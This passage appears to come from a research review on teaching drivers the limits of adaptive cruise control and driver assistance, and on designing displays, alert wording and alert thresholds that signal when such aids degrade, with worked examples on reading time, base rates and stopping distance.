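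The follow-up on real roads shows that drivers forget real limits as well. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 people without ACC experience read the owner's manual and then drive a test car along the same route ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance followed a power law: each doubling of the number of drives brought the same proportional change, so most of the change came early. All three levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km. Limits that the drivers had read about but not encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. Trust therefore settled at a fairly high level while drivers were forgetting some of the reasons for caution. The fixed route probably made this worse, because a limit that didn't come up on the first few drives was unlikely to come up later,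 much as on a regular commute.

A single uneventful drive can undo part of what drivers have been taught about a system's limits. In *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025) followed 29 people through their first use of Drive Pilot on a German motorway. The participants answered a questionnaire before receiving any information, after a short instructional video, and again after the drive. At first they were mostly right about the core functions but had many gaps and misconceptions about the limits. The video made their understanding more accurate and more complete, even for some limits it did not explicitly cover. After the drive, accuracy had risen again but completeness had fallen, particularly for limits that had not come up. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth think drivers need specific instruction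 about rare limits and in-car displays that keep them aware of those limits over time.

*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022) seems at first to contradict this. Researchers recruited 39 people who had bought a car with ACC in the previous six weeks and had never owned one before. The owners completed the same assessment six times over six months. Their understanding improved, mostly in their knowledge of limits.

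What the drivers knew at the start explains much of the difference. Beggiato's road participants had just read the manual, so they knew the full set of limits and could easily forget some. The new owners knew less, and they discovered limits in ordinary driving that no one had taught them. Repeated testing may also have helped, since asking whether the ACC detects stopped cars hints that it might not. The gain was modest. DeGuzman, summarising results that the same researchers published that year, describes the rise in knowledge as only marginally significant, whereas the owners' confidence in their knowledge rose significantly.

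The confidence ratings also showed that some owners knew little but were highly confident, which a knowledge score alone would have missed. Owners who knew a lot at the outset tended to improve over the six months, whether or not they were confident, but those who knew little did not, and some got worse. Drivers who wrongly feel sure of the answers have no reason to open the manual, so designers can't rely on them to look for help.

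At the end of the six months, the owners drove a simulator through events that could exceed the ACC's capability. Their knowledge scores did not predict how well they responded, probably because the pandemic had reduced the sample. Compared with groups from earlier work, the owners fell between the highly trained drivers and those with only nominal training, in both knowledge and driving. In DeGuzman's summary, people whose training was based on an owner's manual took over fastest, followed by the six-month owners and then by people with no training.

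Drivers might learn more from experience that includes rare cases. In an experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), drivers used ACC in four simulator sessions about a week apart. One group faced only routine events, such as a slow vehicle ahead, and another also faced unusual ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. Scores for understanding rose in both groups from the first session to the last.

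Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding users periodically about limits, for example on the car's screen. None of these experiments tested such reminders. A sensible reminder would focus on limits the driver has not encountered, which the car could partly work out from its records.

### Teach the limits, or teach the responsibility

Researchers disagree about what new users most need to learn, and one group wants training to concentrate on specific limits. The researchers in the six-month study argue that drivers' mental models are often weakest on limits, which matter most when something unusual happens. Beggiato concludes that giving users more information about potential problems is better in the long run, since even warnings about problems that never occurred reduced trust only at the beginning. On this view, a driver who doesn't know that ACC can miss a stationary car has no reason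 to be ready for one.

The alternative is to teach drivers that they are responsible for the driving whatever the aid is doing. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) argue for this in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (ADAS are advanced driver assistance systems). In her thesis, DeGuzman argues that there are too many limits to learn and remember. Working memory is small, so viewers may retain little from a video that rushes through a long list, and research on online courses suggests that they lose interest after about six minutes. In her survey of North American drivers, among those who already had experience with the aids, knowing the limits made no significant difference to trust or to how much they intended to rely on the aids. If drivers always watch the road and stay ready to act, they don't need to know in advance what will make the aid fail.

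The two sides disagree more about what makes a person step in than about the facts. If drivers step in because they recognise a dangerous situation, they need to know which situations are dangerous. If they step in because they are in the habit of supervising, a list of dangerous situations adds little and may lead them to assume that everything else is safe.

DeGuzman and Donmez first compared the two approaches in a remote study with training videos. They found no difference in knowledge or intended reliance, and both videos lowered people's trust for scenarios in which the aids might not work. This suggests that a responsibility video can work as well without the list of limitations, though one study can't prove that there is no difference, and this one measured only what people knew and said they would do. In interviews, some people with no experience of such aids were less interested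 in using them after the limitation video, which is a drawback if the aids make driving safer.

The later simulator study, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and colleagues, 2024), measured behaviour. It compared drivers who had no training, limitation-focused training or responsibility-focused training. All drove with a monitor that reminded them to keep their eyes on the road. When nothing in the traffic hinted at a coming event, the responsibility group made fewer glances of three seconds or more at a secondary task than either of the other groups. They also took over sooner than the limitation group.

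DeGuzman and colleagues report that, surprisingly, drivers given limitation-focused training took over more slowly than drivers given no training. Drivers who have just learned a list of limits may lose time checking the road against it before they act, but this explanation is a guess. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that manual-based training produced the fastest takeovers, so the effect may depend on the particular video and events used in this study.

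The responsibility group did even better in events that their training had covered. For example, they spent more of their time looking at the cues that an event was coming. The responsibility video evidently taught them something about particular situations as well as about their role, so the study doesn't show that specifics are useless.

DeGuzman cites Casner and Hutchins, who used pilot training as a model for driver training and arrived at a minimum of 26 things to teach. These cover how the automation works, what people are bad at (such as staying vigilant) and who is responsible for the driving. Unlike pilots, who have to train for their job, most drivers can use a new aid on the day they collect the car.

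### Watching the hazard and failing to brake

The results in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) pose a problem for both approaches. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers used highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary inflatable car or a garbage bag, and the drivers had to act for themselves.

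The researchers had explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders in the car kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. In interviews afterwards, many of those who crashed said they had trusted or expected the car to deal with it.

The result is a problem for the limitation-focused approach because these drivers had heard about the limits. They seem to have known them in general but not applied them to the object in front of them. A driver who has been told that "the system may not respond to stationary objects" must still work out, in a few seconds, that the object ahead is one of these and that the system won't respond this time.

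The test-track result is as much a problem for the responsibility-focused approach. One of the main benefits in DeGuzman's simulator was that people looked away less, but the drivers on the test track were not looking away. They were supervising in the sense that a camera could check, but they did not understand that they had to act immediately. A driver can sincerely accept responsibility for the car and still wait too long because they believe it is about to brake.

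In defence of both approaches, 55 of the 76 drivers did not crash in this way, and more might have done so without the instructions. With a sample of 76, the true share of crashes could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The instructions may have been too brief, or given too long before the drivers needed them. But the drivers also learned during the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared that the car copes, in the same way that first-time users of Drive Pilot dropped limits they had not encountered from their mental models. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make sure that the driver unmistakably understands their part. Instruction before the first drive is unlikely to ensure that understanding by itself.

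### Which training changed what people did

Many training experiments measure only what people know, so their results are weak evidence of how people drive. Two experiments in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (2025), with 60 people in each, measured both knowledge and simulated driving. All the participants received some training, completed a questionnaire before and after it, and then drove a simulator through situations that the aids were not designed to handle.

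In the first experiment, everyone learned what each aid was for, how to switch it on and off, and what its limits were. One group received only this. Another group also answered questions and received feedback, and a third also learned about driver-related issues such as distraction and overtrusting the technology. In the second experiment, the researchers compared video with training in a real car, and passive demonstration with interactive practice. Knowledge generally improved with every kind of training. It improved most with feedback, and more in the car than on video.

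The researchers found no evidence, however, that any type of training led to significantly better decisions about switching the aids off where they would not work reliably. Some groups responded faster or steered better in particular comparisons, but not consistently. Every participant received some training, so the experiments can't show whether training is better than none. Each group had only about 15 to 20 people, so the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit. Of the types tested, the training on distraction and overtrust was the closest to responsibility-focused training, and its results don't clearly support that approach.

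Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, got a better result with a different decision, whether to switch the automation on. They divided 45 drivers into three groups of 15. One had no training, one read an owner's manual, and one took an online course. The course showed 20 clips of everyday roads, including 17 in which the automation could not function reliably. After each clip, drivers answered questions and saw the correct answers. The course also taught an acronym for the steps of activating the system. All three groups then drove a simulator and made the decision in five scenarios.

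Both groups trained on specific limits made better decisions than the untrained group. The course did not clearly improve decisions more than the manual did, but the people who took it found the decisions easier and less demanding, and had more complete mental models of when they could use the automation.

Knowing an aid's limits seems more useful for deciding whether to switch it on than for deciding when to take over. Timing may explain the difference. Drivers about to switch an aid on are already driving and paying attention, and they can usually wait. By the time they have to take over, they have been watching the aid succeed and must suddenly notice that this time is different. The comparison is loose, though, because the two sets of researchers used different systems and tests.

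The format of the training also matters, but the evidence is thin. *Assessing Training Methods for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that video training led to better simulator performance and more accurate mental models than text. The table separates the experiments that measured behaviour from the one that did not.

| Experiment | Training compared | Measured behaviour? | Main result |
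|---|---|---|---|
| DeGuzman and Donmez, remote | Limits; responsibility | No, only knowledge, trust and intentions | No difference in knowledge or intended reliance |
| *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* | None; limits; responsibility | Yes: glances and takeover time | Fewest long glances with responsibility training; slowest takeovers with limitation training |
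| Körber and colleagues | Limits stressed; limits played down | Yes: takeover time | Slower takeovers when training played limits down |
| AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 60 people | Basic; with feedback; with driver-related issues | Yes: decisions and driving | Knowledge rose, most with feedback; no clear gain in decisions |
| AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, another 60 | Video or car; demonstration or practice | Yes: decisions and driving | Knowledge rose more in the car; no clear gain in decisions |
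| Merriman and colleagues, 45 people | None; manual; online course | Yes: switching the automation on | Better decisions with either manual or course |
| *Assessing Training Methods for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* | Video; text | Yes: accuracy and reaction time | Better performance with video |

A designer has perhaps six minutes of a new user's attention, which should go first to the limits that the aid can't detect. The detection column of the table of degraded modes shows which these are. At these limits the driver gets no alert and has only their own knowledge to go on. Where there is an alert, it can make up for a good deal of missing knowledge. In Moeckli and colleagues' study, almost none of the drivers knew that their own ACC didn't respond to stopped vehicles, yet only one of the 24 failed to respond to the ACC's alerts when critical events exceeded its limits. It would help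 to show each undetected limit as the driver would see it through the windscreen, ask what the car will do, and correct the answer. The car can repeat the lesson a few weeks later for any limit that the user still hasn't encountered.

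## What the signal should show, and in what form

A car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) can continuously show the driver how close the ACC is to its limits, or it can warn the driver only when the ACC reaches one. Engineers call the second approach display by exception.

The argument for display by exception is that a constantly moving display may draw drivers' eyes away from the road, even though on most trips it shows nothing urgent. Seppelt and Lee argue for continuous display, because people who get a message only when the ACC fails have no chance to learn what an approaching limit looks like. Someone who has watched the ACC cope with many ordinary situations may notice when one is different and step in early. Perrier, Louw and Carsten, who tested human-machine interfaces (HMIs) in *Usability testing of three visual HMIs for assisted driving*, add that a driver can check a visual display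 at any moment with a short glance, whereas a sound is gone once it has played.

Silent failures are another reason for designers to consider continuous display. An aid can warn only of limits it detects, but a driver who can see what the aid is doing may notice a problem that the aid has missed.

### Drawing the braking limit on a screen

Seppelt and Lee designed their display with a method called ecological interface design. The designer first works out which physical constraints govern a task, and then draws them so that people can see them directly instead of having to calculate. For following another car, they chose three quantities:

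time headway = gap ÷ own speed

inverse time to collision = closing speed ÷ gap

range rate = own speed − speed of the car ahead

Time to collision would be awkward to draw, because it is infinite when both cars travel at the same speed. Its inverse is zero in that case and increases with the danger.

A small screen on the dashboard showed a single yellow shape. Its vertical position showed the headway, its height showed the inverse time to collision, and its width showed the range rate. The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver was closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. Fixed dashed lines marked a headway of 1.5 seconds and the point at which the ACC reached its maximum braking of 0.28 g, about a third of the car's braking power.

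Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a gap of 37.5 metres. The headway is 1.5 seconds and the inverse time to collision is zero. The car ahead then brakes to 15 metres per second, and the gap shrinks to 25 metres before the ACC has slowed the driver's car. The headway is now 1 second, the closing speed is 10 metres per second, and the inverse time to collision is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4, so the cars will collide in 2.5 seconds if both hold their speed. On the screen, the shape has dropped below the headway line and become taller and wider. The car ahead also looks bigger through the windscreen, but drivers are slow to notice the start of that change.

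To show that rain was weakening the radar, the display instead faded the shape from bright yellow to light grey as the rain got heavier. The shape froze when the radar lost the car ahead and jumped to its new position when the radar found the car again.

Twenty-four people tested the design in a simulator, some with the display and some without. Each made four 20-minute drives, two of them with an ACC they could switch on and off. In one of these, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the ACC could. In the other, rain interrupted the radar. The researchers told everyone about the ACC's maximum braking power but didn't explain the dashed lines.

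The display helped when the ACC reached its braking limit. Drivers who had it braked more often and sooner, at a headway of about 1.5 seconds regardless of how long the failure lasted. Drivers without it reacted more slowly in the longer failures. They had five collisions, while drivers with the display had none.

Five collisions are few, and the statistical test treated them as independent events. Each drive could include up to 44 failures, so one or two people may have had several of the collisions. Failures were also far more frequent than on a real road, and the researchers paid a bonus for holding a 1.5-second headway, which gave drivers a reason to watch for small changes in the gap. The researchers think the display might help even more where failures are rare and drivers have stopped expecting them, but drivers might also stop looking at the display.

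Across all 163 driver takeovers from the ACC, the display had no significant effect on the shares of safe and unsafe takeovers. It did produce more early takeovers in traffic, where drivers with the display made eight of the ten takeovers that came before the hardest braking.

In the rain, the display made no significant difference. Drivers tended to leave the ACC off, so they met few radar failures and braked in response to only 46 of them. The design was also at fault. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading colour was not an effective cue and made it harder to see the shape freeze, which was the real sign that the radar had lost the car ahead. A more basic problem, similar to the one with the A330's stall warning, was that the shape relied on the radar for its information about the gap, so it could not show how the gap was changing while the radar could not detect the car ahead.

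The results only partly address the worry about distraction. While driving, participants listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In the rain, those with the display answered in an average of 2.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. The display evidently didn't overload them, but the task involved only listening and speaking, so it could not show whether the display took their eyes off the road for too long. Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, later supported continuous feedback provided that its visual and mental demands are taken into account. Continuous feedback can also use sound. Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, assessed the benefits and drawbacks of combining visual and auditory feedback, and concluded that continuous feedback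 is a workable way to promote calibrated trust.

The original paper suggests that informing drivers may work better than warning them. The experiment can't show this, because it compared drivers who had the display with drivers who got neither the display nor a warning.

### Sounds, vibrations and brake pulses

A warning at the limit can also work well. *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies* (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2008), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, tested 60 people in a simulator that reproduced the feel of braking. (John Lee worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival research groups.) Participants drove for 35 minutes and repeatedly had to count digits on a screen low in the centre of the car. Starting this task sometimes triggered a braking event, so drivers were usually at least partly distracted when one began. The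 ACC could handle all but two of the events. In those two, the driver had to brake hard to avoid a crash.

Four groups of 12 people drove with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and a warning icon showing two cars colliding. The first group also got a tone, the second a vibration that ran through the seat from front to back, the third a brief pulse of the brakes, and the fourth all three cues at once. The remaining 12 people drove without ACC but had the icon and tone.

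In the two severe events, all the groups kept similar safety margins, and only four crashes occurred in the whole experiment. Drivers who got every cue at once were slower to brake than those who got the icon and tone. People may need time to sort out several sensations that arrive together, though this is a guess. Designers can't assume that adding cues makes drivers respond faster. The researchers thought a brake pulse might naturally draw attention to the brake pedal, but it brought no clear advantage in the severe events. It did give a slightly larger safety margin than the tone in one kind of moderate event, which the ACC could handle by itself.

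These drivers did better than drivers in several earlier studies of ACC failures, and the warning is one possible reason. Another is that the ACC began to brake 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the warning, and drivers could feel the car slow down. No one was tested using ACC without the warning, because the researchers thought such a design would violate existing standards. The experiment shows that distracted drivers can take over when the car warns them that its ACC can't brake hard enough, but without that comparison it can't show how much of their success came from the warning.

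An experiment to rank the two approaches would have to put drivers through the same events with a continuous display, a warning, both, and neither. Lee and colleagues restrict their conclusion to braking limits. They consider unannounced sensor failures a greater threat and suggest research on showing drivers how well the sensors are working. Seppelt and Lee's display included this information, but that part of it failed.

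### When drivers have both

Many designers will want to combine a continuous display with a warning, but He, Kanaan and Donmez found an unwelcome side effect in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*. They had 48 people drive a simulated car with ACC and lane keeping, each with one of three displays. The simplest display showed only whether each aid was on.

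A more informative display projected up to four green bars onto the road ahead. Four bars meant the ACC could cope even if the car in front stopped dead, three meant it could cope with braking of up to 0.8 g, and so on. If the car in front braked too hard for the ACC, the bars turned red, a "brake" icon appeared and three beeps sounded. The most complete display added a small map of the relevant traffic and the paths that other vehicles might take.

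Each driver met eight situations that an alert person could see coming. In one, a line of cars approached a slow tractor, and the cars at the front began to brake before the car directly ahead of the driver did. In the four situations that required the driver to act, drivers with the bars and warning kept a longer gap than those with the simple display, and those who also had the traffic map kept the longest gap.

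But the 16 drivers who had the bars and warning without the map did not act before the event began in any of the 128 situations they faced between them. Once clues appeared in the traffic, these drivers looked at them less and spent more time on a word-matching task than drivers with the simple display. Drivers who also had the traffic map were more likely to act early, or get ready to, than drivers with either of the other displays.

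The warning probably explains this better than the bars do. Seppelt and Lee's continuous display came without a warning, and their drivers used it to act earlier. In the later experiment, the warning was right every time, so drivers lost little by waiting for it. He et al. did not test the bars without the warning, so this is an inference. It suggests that a designer who adds a dependable warning should also give drivers something that keeps them interested in the road. The traffic map did that, but it would be hard to build in a real car, which would need the data from other vehicles and the road network that the simulator supplied.

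Drivers rated the automation more useful and more satisfying with the bars and warning than with the simple display, so user ratings would not have revealed the problem.

### Showing what the aid sees

A camera-based aid can draw a box around each object it recognises. If a pedestrian steps out and no box appears, the driver can tell that the aid has missed the pedestrian. Such displays are among the few ways to reveal failures that the aid itself can't detect or warn about.

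In *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021) tested 18 drivers in a simulator with an aid that could recognise cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or traffic pylons. One group saw the aid's recognition results as boxes on a transparent display above the dashboard. For the first three quarters of each drive, both groups met hazards only in other lanes, where they posed no danger. After two drives, the group that saw the boxes was more likely than the other to say correctly that the aid could not recognise motorcycles. This is encouraging because drivers tend to forget limits that never affect them, as Beggiato's road study found, and the boxes showed drivers a limit without putting them at risk from it.

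The boxes did not help drivers intervene sooner when a car or a row of pylons suddenly blocked their lane. Some drivers said afterwards that they had been looking at the display when this happened. The experiment had too few drivers to rule out a moderate benefit or harm, but these remarks are a reason to take seriously the concern that the display distracts drivers.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 48 drivers each went through six silent failures in a simulated city. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw a green line on the road showing where the car planned to go over the next few seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth had no extra display. During the failures, a box could be missing or the green line could run straight through the hazard.

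After each event, drivers rated their own awareness of the situation and their trust in the system. Those with boxes reported more awareness than those with no display. The green line raised trust, with or without the boxes. Drivers with both displays reported less awareness than drivers with boxes alone, possibly because the view was too cluttered.

No display had a direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. The researchers did find an indirect link, in which the displays were associated with higher awareness, and higher awareness with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, and people who have just avoided a crash may well rate it more highly. More troublingly, the green line made people trust a car that was repeatedly failing to detect hazards, so a designer who judged displays by trust ratings would have preferred the green line to the boxes.

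A display can also show how certain the aid's readings are, as a diagnostic program can attach a confidence level to its answer. The usual example in driving is a 2013 study by Helldin and colleagues. Yang and colleagues describe a display of this kind that calculated the automation's uncertainty in real time from how far ahead the car could detect things through falling snow. Drivers who had it performed better when they had to take over. The approach suits limits that come on gradually, since the driver can see conditions worsening before the aid stops working. However, Seppelt and Lee's fading shape also displayed uncertainty, and it failed. Drivers need to be able to tell what is uncertain, and a pale yellow triangle may look like a screen that needs adjusting. Seppelt and Lee suggest lowering the resolution of the image instead, so that the picture looks unreliable.

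### Icons and words

Most cars on sale show less than any of these experimental displays. Perrier and colleagues point out that one ACC may brake the car to a stop while another hands control back to the driver below about 30 km/h, and the display doesn't show which kind the car has. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers* compares three displays for a stop-and-go ACC. All three help drivers know which mode is active, but only the one that imitates a radar screen also helps them know where the detected vehicle is.

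Manufacturers depict the same functions in many different ways, and the differences may matter less than designers think. In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) combined three pictures of ACC, five of lane keeping and three ways of telling drivers to hold the wheel into 45 dashboard images. They showed one image to each of 1,080 people who had used both aids and asked them who was controlling what.

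The pictures of ACC and lane keeping made no significant difference to what people understood. People disagreed widely whatever they saw. Over 30% thought the car was fully in control of speed and distance, and more than 8% thought the driver was. About 16% thought the car was fully in control of steering, and over 18% thought the driver was. The remaining answers fell in between. Kim and colleagues conclude that the way driver and car share control is itself unclear to people, and that a better picture can only partly make up for this.

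Words telling the driver what to do had a clearer effect. When the image included a picture of hands on a wheel and the text "Keep hands on steering wheel", 94% of people correctly answered that they had to hold the wheel most of the time. With the picture alone, 88% did. With neither, 82.5% did, and the rest got the answer wrong or didn't know, even though the survey's introduction had told everyone a few minutes earlier that drivers of such cars have to keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers who haven't just been told this may need the text more than these figures suggest. But the participants were studying a still image at a desk, and a driver who sees the text every day may stop reading it.

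The text instruction also made people more likely to think that the driver was fully in control of steering, although lane keeping was on. This error is fairly safe, but it shows that people use an instruction to work out what the aid is doing. They can also use a symbol of what the aid is doing to work out what they should do. Many cars mark lane keeping with a picture of a steering wheel without hands, and a driver could reasonably take this to mean that hands are unnecessary.

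Researchers can show people an icon and ask whether they understand it, but drivers first have to notice it. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz. The instrument cluster had either a simple or a complex layout, and half the participants received an introduction to it first. After each video, the researchers asked what the aids had been doing.

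The introduction helped people recognise that lane centring was temporarily inactive, and why. Neither the introduction nor the choice of layout helped them recognise whether the ACC had detected the car ahead. Mueller and colleagues suggest that basic training helps people with notifications that may call for action, but not with information that is always on the screen. This is a reason not to rely on a small permanent icon to signal a limit. Drivers need to know that the ACC has not detected the car ahead as urgently as they need to know that lane centring has switched off, but the only sign may be a small change in a permanent icon. Position may be part of the problem, since Moeckli and colleagues recommended moving the ACC icon to a more visible place.

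### Giving the reason

Drivers do not always understand why a car has asked them to take over, according to research by Naujoks and colleagues that He and colleagues cite. Other work that He and colleagues cite shows that people may need time to regain awareness of the traffic even after responding to a takeover request. They also cite two earlier studies by Naujoks's group as evidence that displaying an aid's limits or reliability can help explain a request and make drivers more aware of the situation. Outside driving, Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people relied on an automated aid more appropriately when they knew why it might make mistakes, according to Seppelt and Lee.

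A reason can show the driver where to look ("stopped vehicle ahead") or suggest how long the limit will last ("heavy rain"). If the driver has only a couple of seconds to act, only where to look matters, and an arrow or a highlighted object will show this faster than a sentence. An explanation of what went wrong can wait until the car is safe.

The signal should also give a reason only if the aid can detect it. Mopar's "Wipe Front Radar Sensor" message has several possible causes, and the ACC may not be able to distinguish between them. Guessing would be worse than giving no reason, because a driver who reads "heavy rain" under a clear sky will doubt the rest of the message.

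### Rewriting a vague alert

Suppose a car has ACC, forward collision warning and a camera-based steering aid. Heavy rain blocks the radar, so the ACC and the collision warning stop working, but the steering aid keeps working. The car chimes and displays "Driver assistance reduced".

The driver learns from the message only that a limit applies, which she already knows from the chime. The message doesn't specify which functions are unavailable, which still work, or what she has to do. The word "assistance" is also too broad, as the message "PROT LOST" was on Air France 447.

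Every added word takes time to read. Perrier and colleagues give two common limits for drivers who are controlling the car themselves: no single glance away from the road should last more than two seconds, and the glances for one task should not add up to more than 12 seconds. Assume that it takes half a second to find the message and that the driver reads four words a second, about the pace of ordinary silent reading. Then:

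reading time in seconds = 0.5 + number of words ÷ 4

A two-second glance is enough for six words. The table gives each part of the new message its own glance.

| What the driver learns | Wording | Words | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit applies | Chime and amber light | 0 | 0 s | 0 s |
| What to do | "Control speed and distance yourself" | 5 | 1.75 s | 1.75 s |
| What has gone | "Adaptive cruise, collision warning off" | 5 | 1.75 s | 3.5 s |
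| What remains | "Steering assist still on" | 4 | 1.5 s | 5 s |
| Why, and for how long | "Until heavy rain eases" | 4 | 1.5 s | 6.5 s |

The vague alert takes 1.25 seconds to read, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 35 metres. The full version takes 6.5 seconds, during which the car travels 180 metres. That is well within the 12-second limit, but it is a long time to look away from traffic in heavy rain when the car has stopped monitoring it too. Real drivers may read more slowly. At two words a second, the full message takes 11 seconds, and even the instruction alone takes three, which is too long for one glance.

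The instruction should therefore come first and stay on the screen by itself for a few seconds, so that a driver who reads nothing else will still do the right thing. The lost functions should come next, because otherwise she may count on a collision warning that will not sound. The other two lines can wait until she has adjusted her speed, or appear when she presses a button. A spoken instruction would let her keep her eyes on the road, and He and colleagues cite research in which sound suited urgent messages better than a visual display. But speech is slow and easy to miss over rain and conversation, so the text should remain for anyone who wants to check it.

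The most important part of the message is sometimes what the aid can still do. In the experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, drivers apparently took the ACC's weak braking as a sign that it was working. A car that detects such a fault could display "Automatic braking weak: brake yourself". Drivers can read those five words at a glance and learn what the aid still does, that it is not enough, and what to do about it.

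The system should also show a message when the limit ends. A driver who has read "until heavy rain eases" could easily assume that the ACC will restart by itself, but in the Mopar case it does not. The message "Adaptive cruise available: press to restart" would correct that assumption, and by then the driver has time to read it.

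## When the signal should come

The full message in the rain example takes 6.5 seconds to read, which is too long for a driver who gets it three seconds before reaching a stationary lorry. After settling the wording, a designer still has to decide how much evidence of degradation should trigger the signal and how much lead time the user should get. Requiring more evidence reduces the lead time, because evidence takes time to build up. A car that signals only on strong evidence of fog has already driven some way into it.

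### How much evidence is enough

Suppose fog, glare or dust degrades a car's camera in 1% of driving minutes. A detector catches 95% of those minutes, and also fires in 2% of the clear ones. That sounds like a good detector. Over 10,000 minutes of driving, or about five and a half months at an hour a day, it produces:

true alerts = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 95

false alerts = 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 198

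share of alerts that are true = 95 ÷ (95 + 198) = 0.32

Only about one alert in three is true, because there are 99 clear minutes for every degraded one. The share of degraded minutes is called the base rate, and it matters as much as the quality of the detector. On a coast where 10% of minutes are foggy, 84% of the same detector's alerts would be true. In a dry region where 0.1% of minutes are foggy, fewer than 5% would be true. A manufacturer that tunes its detector in a foggy place will see a much higher share of true alerts than most of its customers will.

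Counting in minutes may even make the detector seem more reliable than it is. If the 100 degraded minutes come as five 20-minute fog banks, and the car chimes once per bank, the driver hears five true chimes. If the false alerts are scattered, she hears 198 false chimes, so only about one chime in 40 is true. False alerts can also cluster, for instance on a road that faces the setting sun, so a designer has to count the chimes the driver hears.

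The designer could require more evidence before each alert. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false alerts to 0.2% of clear minutes, but the detector now catches only 80% of degraded minutes. Four in five alerts are then true. But 20 degraded minutes pass without a signal, up from five, and the driver experiences each as a silent failure.

Which threshold is better depends on what each kind of error costs. If p is the probability that the camera is degraded, the car should signal when

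p > cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a missed one)

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alert, the car should signal at any probability above 2%, and a designer could rightly accept that most alerts will be false. The rule's weakness is its fixed value for the harm of a false alert. Drivers who hear many false alerts may respond to the next alert late or not at all, so each false alert can also make later true alerts less useful.

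Drivers will also consider more alerts false than the designer does. Even a correct alert is usually followed by nothing, because there is no stopped car ahead in most minutes of fog. A driver who can see the fog will understand the alert, but one whose camera is dazzled by a low sun may dismiss it as another false alarm if the visor shades her own eyes.

### Alarms with more than two levels

A detector usually calculates something like a probability, which an ordinary alarm reduces to yes or no. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested alarms that instead indicate how likely a problem is.

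In the example above, the designer could keep the original, sensitive threshold for a quiet amber message and add a stricter one for a chime. Assume the stricter threshold catches 70 of the 100 degraded minutes and fires in 10 of the 9,900 clear ones.

| Alert | Degraded minutes | Clear minutes | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level only | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Chime | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| Amber message | 25 | 188 | 12% |

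The detector is no better than before, but the driver now has a chime worth acting on immediately and an amber message worth checking the road for. However, a quarter of the degraded minutes the detector catches now produce only the amber message, which is wrong seven times out of eight. If drivers learn to ignore that message, detecting those minutes will not help them.

In the experiment, people did a tracking task while also judging whether a display of four numbers contained a signal. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, either by colour or in synthetic speech. The system could improve performance on both tasks. Its graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. This is encouraging for drivers who are also doing something else, but the participants were judging numbers in a laboratory.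 The experiment provides little evidence about how a driver would respond with three seconds to brake and no memory of what an amber warning means.

### Working back from the stopping distance

Lead time is easier to calculate, at least for a car that has to stop:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond covers 75 metres before braking. Firm braking at 6 m/s² takes another 75 metres, so the car needs 150 metres to stop.

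Now suppose fog cuts the camera's range to 80 metres, and the signal comes when the camera first picks out a stationary car. The driver travels 75 of the 80 metres before she touches the brake and hits the car at about 29 metres per second. A better sound or a shorter message could save her a few tenths of a second at most.

The signal therefore has to come as soon as the camera's range falls below 150 metres, even on an empty road, because the car is then going too fast to stop within the distance the camera can see. Alternatively, the car can slow down. With the same response time and braking, it can stop within 80 metres from about 19 metres per second (70 km/h).

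A car braking gently, at 2 m/s², takes 5.5 seconds and 135 metres to slow from 30 to 19 m/s. If it starts slowing only when it enters a fog bank, it will spend most of that distance going too fast to stop within the range its camera can see. The designer should therefore use the first signs of falling visibility, and perhaps weather reports or data from cars ahead, to start slowing the car earlier.

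All of this depends on the 2.5 seconds. Longer response times change the answer a good deal.

| Response time | Distance needed to stop from 30 m/s | Speed from which the car can stop in 80 m |
|---|---|---|
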